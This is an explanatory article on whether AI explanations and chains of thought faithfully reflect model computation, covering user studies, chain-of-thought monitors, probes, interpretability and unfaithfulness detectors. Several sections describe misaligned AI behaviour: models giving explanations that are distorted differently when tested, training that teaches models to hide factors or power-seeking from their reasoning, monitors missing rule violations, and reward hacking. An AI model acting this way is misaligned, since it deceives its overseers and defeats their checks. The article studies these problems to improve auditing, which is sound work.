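Kim and colleagues followed their small study with an experiment on 308 people. Participants answered eight two-option factual questions with the help of an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. The questions were deliberately difficult, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered any given one correctly. This is why participants who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. The last column below averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

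| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as a useful check should. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

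Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, but only 28% did so if the answer came with an explanation. An explanation can therefore weaken redundancy by making people feel they don't need it.

Sources helped only to a limited extent, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because more careful people were likelier to do so. The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant and that their information tended to be accurate, while other researchers have found that AI search engines often cite sources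 that don't support their answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that worked much like a failed parity check, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Rejecting every answer with a contradictory explanation would have given a hit rate of 25% and no false alarms.

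The participants did respond to the contradictions. They agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues hadn't inserted the contradictions, though, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways. People still accepted more than two thirds of the answers with inconsistent explanations, even though the contradictions were fairly easy to see, so redundancy helps only if somebody checks for contradictions.

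These benefits wouldn't carry over to false accounts of reasoning in the same way. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as a case for why an answer is correct, which leaves open why the model gave it. A link to statistics on short employment and missed payments can confirm that lenders have reason to worry about the former, but it can't show whether the loan program used it. To check that, the reader would need a source about the program.

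Some AI systems do produce such sources. If an AI agent reports that it searched a database before answering, the record of its searches can confirm or contradict the report. The search software writes this record, so the model can't distort it just by describing the search wrongly. However, the record covers only what the agent did, not why it drew a particular conclusion from the results.

### Explanations that people can verify

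*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, offers a general reason for results like these. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either could alone, but had mostly been disappointed. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with such decisions only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the system reasoned doesn't help by itself. They add that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

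For example, suppose a model answers that 8,633 is not prime and explains that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Anyone can check this by multiplying, regardless of how the model found the factors. If the model instead predicts that an employee will resign within a year, it can list the employee's salary, age and length of service, but a manager can't use these to confirm the prediction.

On this view, the best way to help readers is to make each step easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tried this with 125 people in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning Through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They had language models turn a chain of thought into an interactive display, as text, code or a graph.

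| Display | Errors detected | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | About 60 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | About 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

People who used the graph found more errors in less time, so the improvement didn't come from spending longer looking. But the detection rate alone doesn't show whether they judged more accurately or were just more suspicious.

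The displays present the same reasoning in different arrangements. This is fine for finding a miscalculation, which appears in any format. But if a chain of thought never mentions the applicant's postcode, a graph of it won't have a node for the postcode. A tidy graph might even make the reasoning look more complete than it is.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they couldn't solve the problem judged answers correctly 46.7% of the time when they saw only an answer and 58.9% of the time with the reasoning trace. The trace seemed to help them even though they presumably couldn't verify the whole solution, which might seem to count against Fok and Weld. However, people can spot a bad step in a problem they can't solve, so partial verification could explain the result. The groups were also small. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation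 (80.0%) or just the summary (79.2%), which fits the claim that explanations matter less to people who can already check.

A more serious objection is that people want explanations for reasons other than deciding whether to accept an answer. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, and the official wants to know whether the lender discriminates by neighbourhood. Confirming that the refusal was a sound business decision wouldn't help either of them. Fok and Weld's argument is about people who make decisions with AI advice, so it neither rules out these other uses nor accounts for them.

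The emphasis on verification also applies to these cases if the account of the model is what gets verified. "We considered your whole file carefully" gives the applicant nothing to test. "We would have approved the same application with two years of employment" is a claim about the program's behaviour, which someone can test by resubmitting the application with that change. Explanations of this kind would make distortion easier to expose if someone can run the test, but they wouldn't reveal an influence that was omitted from the explanation and that nobody thought to vary.

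### When more text makes a checker worse

Extra text can also make a checker miss more violations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of how another, GPT-6 Astra, behaved in a security simulation that involved no real systems. In some of the records, GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of these violations when it saw only a record of the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

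The magazine took the figures from OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a new model. According to the magazine, the card doesn't state how many records were compared or why the checker got worse. If both percentages come from the same records, there must have been at least 37, because no smaller number gives both figures after rounding. With 37 records, the checker would have missed 7 violations without the reasoning and 19 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance unless many of the records were near-copies.

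The missing false-alarm rates matter more, because they would help show whether a checker that misses more violations has become less able to recognise them or only less willing to flag anything. Suppose the checker had flagged 10% of the harmless records when it saw only the actions. If its $d'$ stayed the same and only its threshold moved, the false-alarm rate would have fallen to about 1.4%. Missing more violations in exchange for fewer false alarms would be bad for most security purposes, but a developer could correct it by telling the checker to be stricter. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10%, seeing the reasoning would have made the checker much worse at telling violations from harmless actions, and a stricter instruction wouldn't solve the problem.

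This may have happened because the chain of thought gave an innocent-sounding reason for an action that looked suspicious without it, or because the violation was harder to find in a much longer document. The published account doesn't distinguish between these causes. The test measured missed violations, not how often the reasoning was distorted, but it does show that adding the model's own text to an independent record can make the record less useful for catching violations.

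This doesn't always happen. Exame also describes tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which reading the chain of thought revealed problems that a checker missed when it saw only the actions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for those models, thezvi notes that monitors with access to both could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. That is compatible with the 51% figure, since a checker can miss half the violations and still catch particular attempts.

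A developer could keep the benefit of the reasoning without most of the risk by running two checkers, one given only the actions and the other given both the actions and the reasoning. If a flag from either checker triggered an investigation, the reasoning could add flags but never cancel one. On the records in the British test, the combined miss rate would be no higher than about 19%. There would be more false alarms, because every mistaken flag from either checker would count.

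The two checkers would also need to make different mistakes, and the British test was limited in this respect too. The institute warned of correlated failures, in which models from the same family have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning, and the institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Choosing a checker from the same family as the model it checks risks moving more of the error into the shared part of the earlier arithmetic, where rereading won't reveal it.

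## Checking explanations against internal computation

If one program adds numbers by carrying digits and another looks up stored sums, reading their code would show which method each uses. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to record its activations while it works. The activations behind an answer exist before the model writes any post-hoc explanation of it, so they are evidence about the process that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

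Activations are much harder to read than code. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers. None of these numbers has a label such as "postcode", so researchers have to work out what they represent.

### Reading, changing and translating activations

A *probe* tests whether a particular fact is readable from the activations. Suppose a lender uses a language model, and an auditor suspects that it pays attention to postcodes. The auditor runs many applications through the model, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and notes which applications came from a listed postcode. The auditor then trains a small classifier on most of these records:

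$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If the probe identifies listed postcodes in the remaining applications, the activations contain information about whether a postcode is listed.

However, a model may represent information that it never uses. After reading an application, for example, it probably represents the postcode even if the postcode doesn't affect the decision.

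An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the information it represents. Partway through the computation, the auditor removes or alters the pattern that represents a listed postcode, then lets the model finish. If the decision changes from refusal to approval, the pattern probably contributed to the refusal. The auditor should also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can change an answer. If the intervention doesn't change the decision, the pattern may still have mattered, since models can compensate for missing information.

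Probes and interventions require the auditor to already suspect that postcodes play a role. Other methods translate activations into words without needing a prior suspicion. A *sparse autoencoder* is a program that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature after what those texts have in common.

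The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, translates activations by estimating how they affect what the model writes later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer, the lens for layer $\ell$ is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the average effect of a small change in one token's activations at layer $\ell$ on the last layer's activations, at that token and all later ones. Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The activations incline the model to write the most probable tokens. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the lens for two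 small open models from 1,000 short passages of ordinary text.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between an explanation and internal computation comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a replacement for part of the model's computation, with 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. They drew a graph of how the active features contributed to one another and to the answer 95. To learn what each feature represented, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated the feature.

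The graph showed several parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 fed into a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another worked out the last digit: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" fed into a feature that worked like an entry in a memorised addition table, which led to "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The graph described the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the real one. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which is the result of keeping the estimate and adding 9 and 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the features for the rough size of either number, the estimate weakened and the last-digit path was unaffected.

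By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The same 6-plus-9 feature also helped the model predict the year 1995 while completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

When asked about its method, the model gave the standard school explanation of adding the ones to get 15 and carrying the 1. The researchers traced the answer again in this conversational version of the question and found the same features, so the different wording hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

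The reply was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. It was wrong about the carrying, because the 9 in 95 came largely from the estimate. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

The same method can also support an explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it claimed, and it reached 8 whatever answer the researchers suggested. By contrast, in the trigonometry problem with the false hint that the answer was 4, the model had to multiply a cosine by 5. The graph showed it working backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting that as the cosine. When the researchers changed the hint, the model's reasoning led to the new number.

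### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

Activations can also reveal false order, where the answer was fixed before the reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer from each partial trace:

- A probe read the activations up to the cut. It had to combine many tokens, because probes that read a single token did little better than guessing.
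- The researchers made the model answer immediately, without the rest of its reasoning.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, read the partial text and reported which answer the model had committed to, if any.

On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify an answer. For example, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of its answer before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

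On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improved over a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

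They call reasoning after the answer is settled "performative", which may be too strong. A person who is 90% sure of an answer can still have good reasons to check the other options, and an honest record of that checking would also produce a gap between the probe and the monitor. The trace is distorted only if it leads a reader to believe the answer was still open. DeepSeek-R1's statement that it needed to recall the term does give that impression.

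Much of the later text added little to accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. Even on GPQA's hard questions, a threshold of 80% kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved half the tokens.

Expressions of doubt were more informative. In traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, Boppana and colleagues found 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in other traces. Such moments therefore tend to accompany real uncertainty, but the figures don't support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's reading shifts a lot. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's reading, while GPT-OSS's tended to precede them,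 and the pattern depended on how many steps the researchers counted as close together.

### Detecting individual unfaithful explanations

An auditor needs to know whether a particular explanation is distorted. Detectors are usually tested on FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues' collection of expert-labelled chains of thought. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the chains while answering questions on logic, mathematics, common misconceptions and biology. The experts attributed about 42% of the unfaithful cases to justifying an answer chosen in advance and 58% to steps with no real connection to the question or the answer.

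A common score for detectors is the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (July 2026) examines why many detectors do badly on this benchmark. One standard method deletes each step of a chain in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes:

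$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a \mid \text{chain}) - P(a \mid \text{chain without step } i)\big|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $a$ is the model's answer. A high score should indicate a faithful chain, because the answer depends on what the model wrote. The table gives AUROCs for 633 chains from the two open models.

| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
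| Flag every wrong answer (requires the answer key) | 0.70 | – | – |
| Step deletion, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Step deletion did worse than guessing because it rated faithful chains as more suspicious than unfaithful ones. The paper suggests that a model able to solve a problem can recover from a missing step, as with the square root of 144. A model that has made up a justification for an answer it can't derive may depend on every line of that justification.

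Reversing the score raises its AUROC to 0.67 on right answers but only 0.53 on wrong ones, which is not reliably better than guessing. On wrong answers, the deletion score averaged 0.37 for faithful chains and 0.40 for unfaithful ones. This is plausibly because a model that can't solve the problem can't get back to its answer without the written steps, so the answer depends on them about as much when they faithfully record a mistake as when they are a made-up justification.

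Several other automatic measures also failed on wrong answers. This matters because 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains in the analysed data (69%) had wrong answers. Shen and colleagues' own paper reports 204 of 389 (52%), so the proportion depends on the version of the data. The experts could probably also tell which answers were wrong, and this may have made them more likely to call those chains unfaithful.

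Activations helped detect unfaithful reasoning in some cases where the automatic measures failed. On Llama's wrong answers, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.67 on chains it hadn't seen. Its scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two worked slightly better than the judge alone. But the researchers had only 144 of these chains, and the equivalent probe for Qwen showed no reliable effect. On right answers, the result was clear for Qwen (0.70) but inconclusive for Llama. Probes trained on right answers didn't work on wrong ones, or vice versa, so the researchers found no single internal sign of unfaithfulness.

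### A detector that puts computation into words

Wang and colleagues built a more elaborate detector, VERITAS, on the Jacobian lens. They pair faithful and unfaithful chains that answer the same question, divide each chain into five stages, and compute the average difference between the faithful and unfaithful chains' activations at each stage and layer. They then use the lens to find the words that best match each difference. To score a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly its activations match those words, where in the model the matches occur, and how they change between stages and layers. A simple classifier uses these measurements to judge whether the chain is faithful.

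The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faithful chains that a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Guessing gives 50%. Each figure is an average over two versions of the detector, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 4B. BonaFide is a set of 1,016 chains in which a model followed a misleading hint, and the other four sets make up FaithCoT-Bench.

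| Questions | VERITAS | Ordinary probe | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 87% | 78% | 50% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| Logic | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Common misconceptions | 77% | 59% | 52% |
| Biology | 63% | 54% | 46% |

The average relative advantage over the judge is 38%, although the paper's abstract reports 28.4%. Either figure overstates VERITAS's advantage, because the judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini's AUROC on all the labelled chains in FaithCoT-Bench was 0.782. If its scores for faithful and unfaithful chains follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 71%, which is also VERITAS's average on the four FaithCoT-Bench sets. A better judge that reads only the text might therefore do as well as VERITAS.

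The high score on BonaFide also needs careful interpretation. A chain in that set counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, so a detector can score well by recognising the acknowledgement in the text.

A more basic problem is that other models wrote most of the chains. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text through Llama and Qwen3 and recorded their activations. For a chain by Gemini, VERITAS therefore measures how Llama processes the text. This may be a good way to find suspicious writing, but it isn't evidence of what happened inside Gemini. The probes in *Two Regimes* came closer to measuring the computation behind each chain, because the researchers fed the chain back through the model that had written it.

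VERITAS produces readable reasons for its verdicts. Activations for faithful chains stayed close to words about the material in the question, and words about checking became more prominent later. Activations for unfaithful chains moved early from the question towards words about explaining and reporting.

### Removing what the answer and the explanation share

Detectors of this kind find patterns that accompany unfaithful text, which leaves open whether the patterns affect the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this by intervention in September 2026. They had five open models answer questions directly and again after writing a chain of thought, and kept the questions on which the two answers matched. A sparse autoencoder listed the features that were active each time at the point where the model gave its answer. They then removed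 the features common to both lists from the direct run and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer, and $r$ and $r'$ are the activations before and after the removal.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of unshared features had almost no effect. The amount of overlap poorly predicted how far the probability fell. Among the cases with an above-median fall, 53% had above-median overlap, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two runs can therefore activate many of the same features even if those features do little to produce the answer.

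The researchers treat a large $\Delta p$ as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful. But both runs were about to produce the same answer, so some of the shared features may represent that answer, as a "say B" feature would. Removing these features would lower the answer's probability whatever the chain said. The test shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain, but this could be true even if the chain gave a false account of how the model chose B. In one of the paper's case studies, some of the shared features that affected the answer didn't appear in the chain's text.

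### Can a model observe its own processing?

The small advantage of self-explanations in prediction tests doesn't show that models observe their own processing. To test whether they do, researchers need to change something inside the model that it couldn't learn about from the text.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. They told the model that they might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It almost never claimed to detect a planted thought when there was none.

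Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because adding a concept's pattern makes the model more likely to write words related to it. Stronger evidence is that the model sometimes reported something unusual before writing any such word, so it couldn't have inferred from its own text that a concept had been added. These reports might still come from a narrow mechanism that responds to abnormal activations. That mechanism wouldn't help the model report an ordinary cause, such as a postcode, that leaves the activations looking normal.

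In another Anthropic experiment, researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When the researchers had also planted the word's concept in its earlier activations, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was false.

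Training may make models better at explaining their own computation. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own features, the effects of changing their activations, and the influence of particular input words, using results from interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This is evidence that models have some form of privileged access to their own computation, though a model may also find it easier to learn descriptions of representations it already has. The trained explanations can also reproduce any mistakes in the interpretability results.

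Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a model can put into words form a *global workspace*, a term from theories of human consciousness for a shared store of information that many mental processes can use. If models have such a workspace, an explanation could draw on its contents but might not be able to draw on computation outside it. This could account for the addition case if the estimate of 92 never entered the workspace, but that is speculation. The lens is designed to find what a model is disposed to say, so it may miss influences that never lead to words, which are the ones an explanation is most likely to omit.

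### When the internal reading is wrong

A description of a model's internal computation is itself an explanation, and it can be distorted in the same ways as the model's own. Anthropic's replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic had an average error of about 22%. Anthropic's researchers grouped the features by hand and left many out of their diagrams. They could show that the model had worked backwards from the hint in the trigonometry problem, but not why it had attended to the hint. They published cases where the method had worked and said it had failed in many others. A reader who concludes from the diagram that nothing else contributed to the answer 95 could be wrong about the process, just as an applicant can be after reading a loan letter.

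Interventions can expose some of these errors, because a wrong diagram will usually predict the wrong effects. A detector trained on labels has no such check. The experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench judged visible signs in the text, so a probe trained on their labels may learn to recognise what looks unfaithful to a person.

Researchers can avoid human labels by constructing unfaithful explanations, but *Two Regimes* found that probes trained on these don't transfer reliably. When seven models were told to justify a given answer, probes could distinguish the justifications from genuine solutions in every model, but Llama's probe scored an AUROC of only 0.43 on the wrong answers that the experts had labelled. Probes trained on reasoning chains in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it transferred better, averaging 0.62 for Llama, but Qwen's showed no transfer when the hints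 came from mathematics questions. The hint labels were also uncertain. The models solved 59% of the same questions when asked once more without the hint, so many of the answers might have changed without it.

Most people who rely on explanations can't use any of these methods. An outside auditor can probe an open model such as Llama, but the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini don't give customers their models' activations, so the auditor has to rely on the developer's report of what a probe found. Even if a lender used an open model, a loan applicant couldn't check its activations unless the lender provided the exact model and the full text the model had received about the application.

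## Distortion that responds to being checked

An auditor who asks a lender for its model has to trust that the lender hands over the one it used to make its decisions. Most checks on explanations require similar trust, because they assume that whatever distorts the explanation behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Imagine three lenders that reject applicants because of their postcode but sometimes give short employment as the reason.

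| Source of the false letters | How the program chooses a reason | If the applicant asks again | If a regulator sends a test application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Gives the true reason, apart from occasional glitches | The second letter is probably true | The letter is probably true, and a large sample will include some false ones |
| Systematic error | Has one template, which cites employment | The second letter is false too | The letter is false, and changing the postcode exposes it |
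| Responsive distortion | Gives testers the true reason and everyone else the template | The second letter is false too | The letter is true |

*Responsive distortion* here means distortion that depends on who reads the explanation or how it is checked. A lender could build it into a system on purpose. A language model could also acquire it in training without anyone intending it, by learning to explain itself differently in situations that resemble a test.

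### Why guarantees against noise don't apply

The parity check in the earlier example missed only about one in 67 messages damaged by accident. But someone who knows the rule can flip two digits, and the check will miss the change every time. To guard against tampering, engineers use codes that depend on a secret key, which only the sender and receiver hold. These codes don't protect against a dishonest sender, who can attach a valid code to a false message.

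Audits by sampling have the same weakness. If 20% of a lender's letters are false and an auditor compares 30 random letters with the program's log, the sample will contain at least one false letter 99.9% of the time. But if the lender knows in advance which letters the auditor will pick, it can make those letters true, and the auditor will find no false ones even in a sample of 300. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the letters at random after the lender has sent them, as long as the lender can't alter the log.

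### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, analyse a provider that wants to hide its reasons. They compare it to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their shoes. They also cite a study that found Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular adverts to be incomplete and sometimes misleading.

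They divide each application $x$ into permitted fields $x_l$ and forbidden fields $x_d$, such as the postcode. A program $C$ is legitimate if changing the forbidden fields never changes its decision. The applicant sends one application and receives a decision and an explanation. To make lying as hard as possible, Le Merrer and Trédan require the explanation to match the applicant's file and to lead to the decision, both of which the applicant can check. A dishonest lender can still proceed like this:

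1. It makes the decision using every field, including the postcode, so that $y = C(x)$.
2. It looks for another rule $C'$ that ignores the postcode and gives the same decision for this file, so that $C'(x_l) = y$.
3. It sends the decision with an accurate explanation of $C'$.

A suitable rule always exists, because the lender could use one that refuses this exact file and accepts all others. Many suitable rules are more natural than that. With two possible decisions, every rule that refuses this file has an opposite that accepts it, so exactly half of all the rules that ignore postcodes are suitable. The lender might write to an applicant with eight months in their job, "We refuse anyone with less than a year in their job." An honest lender with that rule would send the same decision and the same letter, so the applicant cannot tell the two lenders apart.

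A second application can expose the lender. Two applications form an *incoherent pair* if they match in every permitted field but get different decisions:

$$x_l^1 = x_l^2 \quad \text{and} \quad C(x^1) \neq C(x^2)$$

A rule that ignores postcodes can't produce different decisions for two files that differ only in postcode. Any program that uses postcodes must do so for at least one such pair, or changing the postcode would never change a decision. The tester can find the pair from the decisions alone. The letters matter because they imply that only permitted fields counted, which the pair disproves.

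The two files have to match exactly. If an applicant hears that someone in another postcode got a loan after eight months in their job, the lender can point to that person's higher income.

### How many applications it takes

The original loan program decides by postcode alone, so one pair is enough to expose it. Programs that give the postcode less weight take longer to expose. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a public set of 1,000 German bank customers and treated four fields as forbidden. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the forbidden fields with those of each of the other 49 and counted how often the predicted credit risk changed.

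If a share $p$ of pairs is incoherent, a tester needs $\ln(0.01)/\ln(1-p)$ random pairs for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. The last column applies this formula to their averages.

| Fields replaced | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

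Le Merrer and Trédan give larger numbers of applications, from 160 to 2,555. Their numbers match a 99.9% chance rather than the 99% they state, and they appear to have swapped the figures for employment and age. Either way, an ordinary applicant couldn't send that many applications, but a regulator could.

They also connect the search to a common measure of discrimination. Let $b$ be the approval rate for unlisted postcodes and $\alpha b$ the rate for listed ones. If everyone whom the lender approves from a listed postcode would also get approval elsewhere, then the chance that a pair is incoherent is

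$$b - \alpha b = b(1-\alpha)$$

With approval rates of 60% and 48%, this is 12%, and 37 pairs are enough for a 99% chance. With rates of 60% and 58.8%, it is 1.2%, and the tester needs 382 pairs. Severe discrimination is therefore much easier to expose than slight discrimination. Finding no incoherent pair proves that a lender is honest only if the tester has tried every possible application.

### What the pairs assume

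The claim that pairs will expose a dishonest lender depends on several assumptions, while the proof that one explanation isn't enough needs few. The tester has to know every field the program uses, which is realistic for a bank form but not for a social network. Le Merrer and Trédan mention up to 893 features for choosing adverts on Facebook. The program also has to give the same decision whenever it receives the same file. Language models often don't, so a tester has to compare approval rates over many pairs, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion.

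The lender must also accept the test applications, and it could limit how many one person sends. Pooling applications from several people can help. Le Merrer and Trédan point to researchers who used 43 Uber accounts to study how the company's prices rose at busy times.

The hardest assumption to verify is that the lender doesn't recognise the test. Le Merrer and Trédan note that another audit method's guarantees hold only if the provider isn't biasing its outputs to defeat the audit. Their own method has the same limit, because a lender that recognised the second application as a copy of the first could give it the same decision.

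But the bouncer problem can arise without lying. A language model that explains an earlier answer is in much the same position as the lender at step 2, because the answer is already fixed and many sets of reasons would fit it. In the nursing experiment, each of GPT-3.5's explanations made sense alone, and only comparing the versions revealed the influence of gender.

### When training rewards the explanation

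In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The grader is often another language model.

Suppose a lender trains a model with a grader that rewards accurate predictions of who will repay and deducts points whenever the chain of thought mentions a postcode. The model can avoid the deduction by ignoring postcodes or by using them without mentioning them. If postcodes help predict repayment, the second option scores higher, so training will favour it. The chain of thought will then mislead readers by leaving out a factor the model used.

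Even rewarding a model for shorter or more readable reasoning could make its chain of thought a less reliable guide to what it is doing, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI therefore tries to keep its graders from seeing the chain of thought. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, that the ability to monitor models through their reasoning may be fragile.

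The policy removes a reason for the chain of thought to become misleading, but it doesn't reward the chain of thought for being true. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, the reward depended only on the answer, and the models still rarely mentioned the cues they followed. The policy also doesn't cover the explanations in a model's final answers, which are the ones that graders see and most users read.

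### Accidental grading

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of several recent models' training. It found this after building a system to scan past training runs for the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it had used the affected grader in 1.5% of training attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure.

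Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the analysis before publication. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agrees with the analysis and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

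Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be about 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) In a very large training run, this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing the rest of its reasoning. Redwood Research puts the chance that the models learned to suppress something of this kind at about 3%.

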